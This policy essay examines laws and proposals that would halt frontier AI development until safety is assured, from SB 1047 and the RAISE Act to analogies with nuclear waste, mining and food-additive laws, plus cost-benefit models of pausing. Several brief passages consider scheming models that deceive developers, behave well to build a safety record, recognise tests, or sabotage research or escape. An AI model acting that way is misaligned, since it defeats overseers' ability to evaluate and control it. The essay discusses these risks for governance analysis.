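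OpenAI has since asked for a condition that would apply to its rivals as well. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says its pause on training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. It proposes limiting how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each successive threshold. The first check would be on how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said exactly where that threshold would be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

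## Laws that forbid an activity until it is shown to be safe

A law, unlike a company's promise, can bind every developer in a country, and no developer can repeal it alone. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years, while some laws in other fields have made people wait decades for proof of safety.

Such laws have so far been difficult to enact for AI. Legislators in California and New York have each passed a bill forbidding companies to use models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other after legislators agreed to a rewrite that removed the prohibition.

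### "Reasonable assurance" in California

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in February 2024. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and others of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. A developer that could make this inability argument was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

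A developer that could not make that determination could still train the model, but it needed a written safety protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" either that the model would not be hazardous or that safeguards would prevent critical harm. It also could not begin training if there remained an unreasonable risk that a person, "or the covered model itself", might use the hazardous capabilities to cause such harm. This provision could have led to a de facto pause because it applied before training and covered a model acting on its own.

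Critics of California bill SB-1047 said nobody could comply with it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. Researchers at Caltech called the required confidence "virtually impossible", according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). By then, however, the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission must also find reasonable assurance that a reactor will not endanger the public before it issues an operating licence, and it has licensed dozens of reactors.

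In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) answered that the bill did not require developers to reduce the risk to zero, which would be impossible, or to get a licence, and that it did not ban the training of any model. No agency had to approve a training run, but the February text forbade a developer to start one while an unreasonable risk remained.

The critics were probably wrong about 2024's models. Wiener thought those models lacked the capabilities in question, so their developers could have relied on that inability. The critics had a better case about models past the assurance threshold, because a strict court could have decided that no developer had reasonable assurance for such models.

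In August, Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm. The amendment changed the test from what the evidence showed to how the developer acted. A developer can take every reasonable precaution and still not know whether its model is scheming. Courts could also have compared a developer's precautions with those of other developers, so a weakness they all shared might have counted as reasonable.

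The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that passed, no longer forbade anyone to start training. If a model posed an unreasonable risk, the developer could not release it or use it for anything beyond training and evaluating that model. Tarn could therefore have trained a dangerous Tarn 5, but could not have used it to develop Tarn 6. A rule about release alone would have missed that risk.

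Enforcement was weaker because no reviewer had to approve anything in advance, and the state could seek civil penalties only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings attributed the limit on penalties to a request from Anthropic. It expected the change from assurance to care to reduce rigour in safety and increase legal certainty.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill even though the wording that critics had attacked most was already gone. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could keep pace with the technology. He did not repeat the charge that compliance was impossible.

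### The AI laws that followed

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 1047 a stricter version of it. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. It sets no level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

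New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill in June 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, forbade large developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It counted a developer's own use of the model as deployment, except for training, development and evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports Governor Kathy Hochul's objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it.

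The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text before the New York State Senate (2026) removes the prohibition and lowers the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. It does forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. To comply, a company must file its name, addresses, owners and contacts, and pay a share of the office's costs.

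The act does cover scheming, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it within 72 hours but does not have to stop using the model.

Both states can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. If Tarn's framework promised to stop training if it lacked worst-case assurance, that promise would have legal force. But Tarn could change the framework, and the New York act would only require it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The risk of a fine also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against making the promise. In May 2026 a New York senator introduced a bill that would partly address these problems. It would give regulators until July 2028 to set minimum standards for the frameworks (New York State Senate,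 2026).

The European Union comes closest to setting a condition on development. Its AI Act requires companies to manage the "systemic" risks of their most capable models, and a Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the Code commit to a framework for keeping those risks "acceptable" (text at artificialintelligenceact.eu), and to proceed with development, release or use only if the risks are acceptable. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, follows the same rule in its sample *Safety and Security Framework* (2025).

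The Code of Practice's wording could halt training, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the developer also writes the criteria for what is acceptable and decides whether it has met them. The Code is voluntary (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), and companies may show compliance with the EU AI Act in other ways.

| Rule | What it forbids | Could it stop training? | Status |
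|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as introduced | Starting training while an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | Amended |
| SB 1047, as passed | Release, or use beyond training and evaluation, at unreasonable risk | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Breaking one's own published framework | Only if the framework requires it | In force |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Deployment, including internal use, at unreasonable risk | No | Rewritten before taking effect |
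| RAISE Act, as amended | Breaking one's own framework, or operating without a filed statement | Only if the framework requires it, or the company fails to file | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceeding when systemic risk is unacceptable | Yes, but the developer judges the risk | Voluntary; the underlying Act is enforceable |

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than many companies' legal bills. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million, which could influence a decision about a frontier model.

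The Commission has moved slowly and has few people to evaluate models (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Its strongest powers concern the European market, so a company that kept a model inside its American offices might escape them. Amodei has proposed giving the US government the power to block training, which goes further than any of these laws.

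### Nuclear waste in California

California had already set a much stricter condition for nuclear power. In June 1976 it barred new plants until the state's energy commission found that a way to dispose of high-level waste permanently had been demonstrated and that the responsible federal agency had approved it. Four reactors already under construction were exempt. In 1978 the commission found that the condition had not been met. San Diego's electricity company gave up a planned plant the same year, after legislators refused to exempt it.

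California's law survived a challenge in the US Supreme Court in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of reactors, but the court accepted that California's purpose was economic, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste might become very expensive. State AI laws could face a similar challenge. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. A state law whose stated purpose is safety could not use California's defence if Congress reserved AI safety to the federal government.

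By 2025 the condition had been in force for 49 years without being met. Congress did set up a national disposal programme in 1982 and chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only candidate site in 1987, and the government spent about $15 billion on it. California's law was at most a small part of the reason for this work, because waste was accumulating at reactors all over the country. In 2015 federal reviewers concluded that the Yucca Mountain design met most of the requirements, including those for long-term safety. By then the project had lost its funding, largely because of opposition in Nevada.

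California's utilities suffered from the halt but could not end it, since only the federal government could open a repository. A similar condition on AI would give developers a stronger reason to look for the missing method, because they employ many of the people most able to find it. But the history of Yucca Mountain suggests that a rule that also requires approval from a distant authority can stay in force after the technical problem is solved.

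The law's effect is hard to determine. American utilities ordered no new reactors anywhere in the country for about three decades after 1978, mainly because of cost and weak demand. The lack of orders probably helped the law last, since few companies wanted to build what it prohibited. Wisconsin repealed a similar condition in 2016 and Kentucky in 2017, when interest in reactors was returning and the country still had no permanent waste repository.

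### Sulfide mining in Wisconsin

Rock that contains sulfides can produce acid when miners expose it to air and water, and the acid can carry metals into rivers for centuries. In 1998 Wisconsin stopped issuing permits for mines in such rock until the applicant could identify a mine in the United States or Canada that had operated in similar rock for at least ten years without causing this pollution. The applicant also had to identify one that had been closed for at least ten years without causing it. Supporters called this the "prove it first" law.

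The condition did not require certainty, and a state official could check it from records. However, only finished examples could satisfy it. An engineer who invented a clean method in 1998 could not have satisfied the law before 2008, however good the method was, because somebody first had to run a mine with it for ten years.

The company behind a proposed mine near Crandon, Wisconsin, offered three existing mines as the proof the law required. It still had no permit in 2003, when two Native American tribes bought the site and ended the project. There is little sign that the law led to cleaner mining methods. A company that developed one would have gained access only to Wisconsin's deposits, and it could mine elsewhere without the proof. No mine had opened under the law when the legislature repealed it in 2017, after almost twenty years. Supporters of repeal cited jobs and better technology.

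A comparable rule for AI would require a system of similar capability with a long clean record. Wisconsin could require such a record for mines because other places allowed mining and bore the risk. If every country adopted the rule for superintelligence, nobody could create the first record. If only one did, it would be relying on another country to build superintelligence first, and a catastrophe there might spread across borders.

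### Cancer and food additives

In 1958, the US Congress required manufacturers to show that new food additives were safe, which regulators understood as a reasonable certainty that they would do no harm. Manufacturers have met that standard many times. Congress also added an exception, named after Representative James Delaney, under which an additive found to cause cancer in people or animals cannot count as safe, whatever the dose.

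The Delaney clause therefore bans an additive once regulators accept a finding that it causes cancer, even if the manufacturer shows that the risk at normal doses is tiny. In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to exempt two dyes from a parallel clause for colourings. It estimated the lifetime cancer risk at one in 19 billion for one dye and one in nine million for the other. If all 240 million Americans of the time had used both, these estimates would imply about 0.01 extra cancers from the first and 27 from the second. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the clause allowed no exception, even for trivial risks.

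The rule also became stricter, though its wording didn't change, because chemists learned to detect much smaller traces and toxicologists tested more substances. A zero-tolerance rule for AI would have the same problem. If any sign of deception disqualified a model, better interpretability tools would disqualify more models, and developers would have a reason not to improve them.

Congress intervened when the clause threatened a popular product. In 1977 the FDA proposed to ban the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. Congress suspended the ban within eight months and required a warning label instead. Later research indicated that the tumours arose through a mechanism specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. The dispute encouraged research, but the findings helped saccharin only because Congress had kept it on sale. Manufacturers also turned to other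 sweeteners, which was often easier than defending an old one.

In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and applied the standard of reasonable certainty to them. The clause still covers additives and colourings. In January 2025 the FDA used it to withdraw approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food, although the agency said that the dye causes cancer in rats through a mechanism that does not occur in humans. The clause can still require regulators to withdraw approval when they would not have done so based on the size of the risk alone.

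### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

These three laws lasted far longer than any AI company's promise. But they are a biased sample, because they are well known for surviving in a strict form, which the AI prohibitions in California and New York did not do. Interest in the forbidden activity was also often weak. When interest is strong, a legislature can act quickly against a ban, as the saccharin case shows. A halt on new AI models would take away less than a saccharin ban, since people could keep using existing models, but investors would have far more money at stake.

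International competition would add to the pressure. Wisconsin gave no rival country a military advantage by leaving its copper in the ground, and Californians could buy nuclear power from an Arizona plant that some California utilities partly owned. AI companies, unlike ore deposits, can also relocate. OpenAI argued in 2024 that companies would leave California if SB 1047 passed, as Fortune (2024) reported. The threat may have been exaggerated, and a law can cover everyone who sells in a large market, as the EU's does. But such a law cannot stop a foreign government from training a model for its own use.

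A local halt also protects people less when the danger can cross borders. Wisconsin kept acid out of its own rivers by refusing a mine, whatever miners did in Arizona. But if California refused to let anyone train a dangerous model, Californians could still be harmed by one trained in Texas or Shanghai. Most of the benefit of a state's AI condition therefore depends on whether it influences what happens elsewhere.

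A good safety record can also be weaker evidence for an AI model than for a mine. Ten years without an accident at a mine are a fair guide to the eleventh, but a scheming model could behave safely just to build a good record.

California's commission could leave its 1978 finding in place for decades because reactors and their waste changed slowly, but AI is changing faster. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, then after four years a developer will be able to match a model at that limit with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations and fall outside both laws. Newsom's objection to size-based thresholds is therefore much stronger over four years than over one. SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the computing threshold every year, but it would still have exempted new models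 that cost less than $100 million to train.

Legislatures are also slow to act. New York passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and even the weakened version takes effect about 18 months later. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it grows more than twentyfold in that time. If a legislature waited until models were close to the assurance threshold, they would probably cross it before the condition passed. If it acted early, it would have to write the condition before anyone knew what evidence would be adequate, and then resist changing the condition the first time it stopped a company.

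## What a halt would cost and what it would buy

A legislature is more likely to leave a condition in force if it believes the halt does more good than harm. During a halt, people go without the benefits of more capable AI, including medical treatments that will arrive too late for some of them. But safety researchers get more time, which should lower the chance of a catastrophe when development resumes. Extending the halt by a year is worthwhile as long as the reduction in risk over that year outweighs the benefits lost.

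### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that going ahead today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, that each year of safety research removes a quarter of the remaining risk, and that each year of delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%. If the risk is *p* now and would be *p*′ after another year, waiting is worthwhile when *p* − *p*′ is greater than 0.01 × (1 − *p*′). The last factor is there because delay reduces value only if the outcome is good.

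One year of waiting lowers the risk from 20% to 15%, a gain of five points for a loss of less than one. By the sixth year the gain is 1.2 points, still more than the loss. A seventh year would gain only 0.9 points, less than the loss, so the best halt lasts six years and ends with a risk of 3.6%. If a good outcome today scores 100 and a catastrophe scores 0, going ahead immediately is worth 80 and the six-year halt about 91.

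Safety research might slow during the halt because researchers have no better models to study or some leave the field. The table shows how the best halt changes with the pace of research.

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best length of halt | Risk at restart | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years | 1.3% | 94.9 |
| 25% | 6 years | 3.6% | 90.8 |
| 10% | 8 years | 8.6% | 84.3 |
| 5% | 4 years | 16.3% | 80.4 |
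| 4% or less | No halt | 20% | 80.0 |

As research slows, the best halt at first gets longer, because the work takes more time. If research slows much further, the best halt gets shorter again and achieves almost nothing.

A worst-case requirement ends the halt only when a developer meets the standard, regardless of this calculation. Under Greenblatt's limit of 0.25%, the halt would last 16 years if research removed a quarter of the risk each year, and it would score 85, which is worse than stopping for six years but better than not stopping. If research removed only 10% a year, the halt would last 42 years and score 65, far below the score for going ahead immediately. Both results depend on the assumption that a reviewer could tell when the risk had fallen far enough.

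### Counting only people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a fuller version of this calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would raise life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

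If people can wait for safety research, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p*₀ is the risk today, *r* is the continuous yearly rate at which research reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). In the worked example, *p*₀ is 20% and *r* is 0.288, which removes a quarter of the remaining risk each year. The best wait is then 3.3 years, and the risk at launch is 7.8%.

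The wait is this short partly because the model uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. In reality about 0.7% of people die each year, since most deaths come late in life. With that rate, the formula gives a wait of nearly eight years and a risk at launch of about 2%. The model therefore considerably overstates how many people would die during a wait of a few years.

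In most of Bostrom's scenarios, a low initial risk favours launching as soon as possible, and a higher one favours waiting, usually for less than ten years. Much longer waits are best only when the risk starts very high and research makes slow but real progress. The best wait is longer for people who value future years less or are reluctant to gamble with their lives, and usually shorter for people who expect a much better life after the launch.

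A pause is also more useful at some stages than at others. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many scenarios the best plan is to reach that point quickly, sometimes even faster than companies would by default, and then pause for months or a few years.

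That plan would apply the assurance threshold to wide deployment but not to training. It works only if researchers can safely keep and study the finished system. In Bostrom's model they can, because a catastrophe happens only at launch. If a scheming system could sabotage research or escape while researchers studied it, hurrying to build one would make the danger arrive sooner.

Bostrom also adds safety tests to the model. A system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time, so developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. A scheming system that recognised the tests would fail much less often, so developers would launch too early. He thinks allowing development and deployment only after a system meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that sensible criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

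The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born. If it also counts people who might live over the coming thousands of years, extinction destroys vastly more value, and a year's delay loses almost nothing by comparison. If each year of delay loses one millionth of the value of a good outcome instead of 1%, the best halt in the worked example lasts 38 years instead of six.

Bostrom doesn't claim to have settled this. In his opening note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he left future people out of the analysis and that other factors would matter to an overall judgement. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he adds that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance.

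In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström objects that the paper argues for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so his objection is partly about people now alive. Governments rarely give much weight to the distant future, so a narrower calculation that counts only the remaining years of living people is relevant to what they might do. But that calculation leaves out many living people's wish for humanity to continue after them.

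Even when future people are counted, waiting for near-certainty is not always best, because humanity faces other dangers while it waits. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept larger risks, which is a reason not to let a company or a head of state make the choice alone.

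### Improving safety without delaying AI

Some of the benefit of a halt may be available without one. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a company that uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe over that period, based on an AI Futures Project example, and uses 25% as an alternative.

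The company then moves computing from customers to safety research without changing capability research, so every new capability arrives on its original date. Over the 18 months, customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received from its services, or about two months' worth. Raising the safety share to a constant 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the safety work early, with the same loss to customers, lowers it to 51%. In the alternative case, the chance falls from 25% to 14%.

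Safety work takes less away from customers when it is done early, because the company has less computing to offer them then and its models are weaker. Early work also protects against more of the danger, most of which comes later. In the best plan Gan found, the company starts with more than a third of its computing in safety research and returns to 5% by the time capabilities are halfway to the endpoint.

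If customers lose this much service, slowing capability research as well would lower the risk by less than one more percentage point. Slowing it helps more when customers have already lost 69% of their services. The best plan without any slowdown then leaves a 30% risk, while slowing capability research lowers it to 21%, or to 14.5% if customers could not use the computing freed when the research ends.

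Gan's result also depends on the share of computing that goes to capability research. If that share is above 64%, slowing capability research is the better source of computing for safety, because each percentage point taken from it causes less delay. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's computing expenses went to something other than paying customers, though that includes free users and some safety work. From these figures, Gan concludes that Anthropic should slow its capability research to fund more safety research.

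This is a good argument against assuming that every improvement in safety requires a delay. It is much weaker as an alternative to a worst-case requirement, since a risk of 51%, or even 14%, would fail any serious review. The size of the improvement also depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan inferred a figure by treating a safety-case regime as a 12-month pause at the start and using the AI Futures Project's judgement that such a regime would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The model also assumes that knowledge about weaker systems fully protects against stronger ones and that the danger ends once AI dominates top experts.

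Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines what happens when these assumptions change. Part of the risk builds up each month a capable model is in use, and part comes with each step to a stronger model. A pause stops the steps, but the monthly risk continues. An extra month of pause is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained reduces future risk by more than the risk of running the current model for that month. In the basic scenario, this is true until nearly month 16 of 18.

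A slowdown can raise the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which extends development from 18 months to 30, raises the chance by about five percentage points because the company spends more time with each dangerous model.

Gan also tests whether a later pause is better, as Bostrom suggests. A year-long pause at the start, with research computing moved to safety, lowers the risk from 75% to 15%, and no later start does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if safety research becomes much more productive as models improve and early knowledge loses much of its value. When productivity triples and half the knowledge fades, the best time to pause is about nine months in, which brings the risk to 27% instead of 30%. The case for rushing to a late pause is therefore weak in this model, partly because AI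 can be dangerous in it before launch.

A requirement that fixes the acceptable risk delays development by an unpredictable amount. Gan simulates a risk limit of about 5% a month across three companies. At the estimated productivity of safety research, development falls up to 12 months behind schedule. At half that productivity it falls 25 months behind, and at a quarter, 52 months. A government that set a worst-case standard without knowing how productive the research was would be making a similar open-ended commitment. A pause of fixed length would avoid this, but the risk remaining at its end would be unknown.

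### How much time current proposals would buy

Direct limits and voluntary delays would provide much less time than seems useful under these models. The AI Futures Project has estimated the effects of several such measures. The last column below applies those estimates to the worked example, in which research removes a quarter of a 20% risk each year.

| Measure | Estimated delay | Risk left in the worked example |
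|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 19.96% |
| A 14-day waiting period for new models | About 2 weeks | 19.8% |
| A 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months | 19.1% |
| A 15% cap on computing for capability research | About 1 year | 15% |

The estimates measure delay to slightly different events. For the waiting periods, Lifland estimates how much later AI would fully automate AI research. The delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work is longer, at three and a half to five months for the 60–90 day version and about four weeks for the 14-day version. For the pretraining delay, he estimates how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Larsen and Dean estimate how long the cap would delay an explosion in AI capabilities.

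In the model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run causes a delay of only a few days, because its researchers can keep improving their methods and apply them when the run begins. Lifland thinks the model slightly understates this delay.

The estimate for the 60–90 day waiting period assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. All his figures are medians of very wide ranges. The cap would also start in January 2027, and Larsen and Dean describe its one-year figure as rough. In the underlying model, AI speeds up AI research, so a limit that weakens this feedback early can delay later milestones by longer than the limit lasts. That is why the delay to white-collar automation is longer than the waiting period.

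Growth in computing shortens the delay a slowdown produces. In Gan's model, a company that halves its share of computing for capability research reaches the endpoint about four months late, because its total computing keeps doubling every six months. Without that growth, the delay would be seven and a half months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how slower growth in computing would affect AI progress. In its simple model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. If that length had been doubling every four months, it would double every eight, and an eightfold increase would take two years instead of one. The result assumes that researchers need more computing for experiments to keep improving algorithms. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable, since it rules out an explosion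 in AI progress driven by software alone.

None of these measures would provide the six years that the worked example calls for. They might still be worth having if companies used the time gained for safety research or governments used it to agree on a longer slowdown.

### Who would restart development

The calculation so far assumes that development resumes under the same conditions in which it stopped. Leicht disputes this in *Press Play To Continue*, a response to a bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would halt data centre construction. He thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions, because computing is scarce enough to prevent sudden jumps, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If the United States stopped alone, he expects chips, money and researchers to move elsewhere, possibly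 to countries whose governments care less about safety or public opinion.

Advocates of a pause usually answer that they want an international treaty. Leicht thinks they would get a domestic ban instead, because it is much quicker to pass and the politicians supporting it would want a success before the next election. Many of their allies care more about jobs or electricity prices than about catastrophe, so they might drop the parts that matter most for safety, such as limits on internal development.

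This is a strong argument against a national ban on data centres. It applies less to an assurance threshold, because Tarn could keep selling Tarn 4 and investors would have less reason to leave. But the threshold would still stop Tarn's most advanced work, and researchers who wanted to continue it could move abroad.

If Grace is right that the world would eventually restart AI development, it matters even more who restarts it and under what conditions. Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that it would. The people with the power to end a halt are rarely very old or very sick, so each generation of them may prefer to wait a few more decades.

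The worked example can include both worries. A six-year halt scores 91 if development resumes at a 3.6% risk. Going ahead immediately would be the better choice only if worse conditions raised that risk above 15%. If conditions are no worse but the halt might become permanent, and a permanent halt scores zero, the halt is worthwhile when the chance of permanence is below about 12%. The zero score is harsh, since people would still be alive and could keep using existing AI. But if safety research removed only 5% of the risk each year, even a 1% chance of permanence would cancel the benefit of the best halt.

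Development could also restart too fast, as Belrose warned. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that restricting computing power leads to rapid progress later only if someone suddenly lifts or evades the restriction and developers can then largely catch up. A government could therefore reduce this danger by raising the limits gradually. A worst-case requirement that applies again at each level would do this automatically.

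Catching up quickly after a pause can reduce risk. Gan finds that a year-long pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research made no progress during it. The company would have more computing power when it resumed, so it would spend less time with each dangerous model on the way to the endpoint. This assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous at any speed. If faster steps are more dangerous, the benefit could disappear.

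### Building the brakes first

Carlsmith accepts that a halt could do harm but wants governments and companies to become able to stop. In his essay on restraining AI, he lists three abilities that safe development depends on: safety progress (developing new levels of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting the danger), and capability restraint (slowing or steering development when safety requires it). He calls preparing for restraint "building the brakes", and he thinks even people who do not yet want to use the brakes have strong reason to build them.

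A system for slowing or stopping AI development needs some of the same components whether or not anyone expects a long halt. Larsen and Dean say that nearly every way of pacing AI would benefit from verified reports of how companies use their computing power. An international halt would need inspectors, and a domestic one would need a legal power to stop a training run. Governments could set up all of these while development continued.

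Being able to check on a rival matters especially because each side may prefer not to race if the other holds back. In an example Carlsmith gives, the risk of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has good reason to rush if it expects its rival to rush. If it expects the rival to hold back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of risk, and winning may not be worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Both racing and holding back can be stable, and which one happens depends on what each country expects the other to do. Reliable inspection could therefore change what both countries do, even without punishments. Carlsmith acknowledges that it would have little effect on a government that did not believe in the danger.

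Carlsmith worries most that international restraint would concentrate power over AI, or that unwise restraint would give authoritarian governments an advantage. Restraint could also become less effective as algorithms improve. He concludes that the downsides of stopping could sometimes outweigh the benefits, even while a significant risk of misalignment remained.

Another invented example shows when it is better to prepare the means to halt AI development and wait before using them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI is very dangerous, in which case a six-year halt would lower the risk of catastrophe from 50% to 10%. Otherwise, a halt would lower the risk from 2% to 1%. As before, each year of delay brings a 1% loss.

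| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Go ahead, with no ability to stop | 84 |
| Stop now for six years | 91 |
| Build brakes, and stop only if AI proves very dangerous | 94 |

The third policy scores best because it avoids a needless halt if AI turns out to be fairly safe. The score leaves out the cost of building the brakes and assumes that evidence of danger always arrives in time to use them. If the evidence arrived in time in only half of the dangerous cases, the score would fall to 89, and stopping now would be better. Brakes are the better choice here only if the evidence arrives in time in at least about two-thirds of those cases, and a scheming system would try to prevent that.

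## How the prospect of a halt moves the threshold

Whoever chooses an assurance threshold usually has some idea of what will happen if it is crossed. If crossing it means writing a report, nobody has much reason to argue about exactly where it is. If crossing it means a halt of unknown length, developers have a strong reason to want the threshold higher, and people who already want a halt have a reason to want it lower.

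### Good and bad reasons to move a threshold

The harm a halt would do should have some influence on where the threshold is set. Suppose a halt would do the public 1 unit of harm and would prevent a scheming model from doing 100 units. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance that a model is scheming is above 1%. If the halt turns out to do twice as much harm, that figure rises to 2%, and the threshold should move up to the point where models are that likely to be scheming.

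The threshold will be wrong if whoever calculates it counts the wrong losses. A company that bears the full cost of a halt but counts only a tenth of the possible harm would continue until the chance of harm reached 10% rather than 1%, and it might sincerely believe that was the right threshold.

A company that wants to avoid a halt doesn't need to calculate where to put the threshold. It looks at what its next model will be able to do and sets the threshold somewhere above that. When a later model comes close, the company finds a reason to raise it.

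Both kinds of reasoning can produce the same sentence in a policy, so an outsider has to look at how the threshold got there. Four questions help:

- Did the authors fix the threshold before any model came near it? People who write a rule years ahead do not know whose product it will stop.
- What did they learn just before they moved it? A study showing that a capability is less harmful than expected is a good reason to raise a threshold. So is evidence that a halt would hurt the public more than expected. The news that the next model will cross it is neither.
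- Has evidence ever moved it down?
- What did they say about models that fall between the old threshold and the new one? Sincere authors should be able to explain why those models no longer need the safeguard.

The answers are inconclusive evidence, because honest revisions also tend to come late, when models are close to having a capability and people learn the most about it.

A company can also keep the threshold unchanged and decide that its model has not crossed it. This is harder to detect than a changed threshold, because anyone can compare two versions of a policy but few people see the measurements.

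### Anthropic's research threshold

From March 2025, Anthropic's policy had two thresholds for AI that does AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set the higher one at a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' progress in one year meant that it would grow roughly a thousandfold. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) kept only the higher threshold, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) redefined it.

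| In force | Threshold | What it required of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 to February 2026 (lower) | AI fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher | Security against non-state thieves, and an affirmative case on misalignment |
| March 2025 to February 2026 (higher) | AI doubles the pace of progress | Security against states at minimum, and probably another affirmative case |
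| From February 2026 | AI compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Security projects, fuller logging, alignment assessments and Risk Reports |
| From July 2026 | AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or automation probably doubles the pace of progress | The same |

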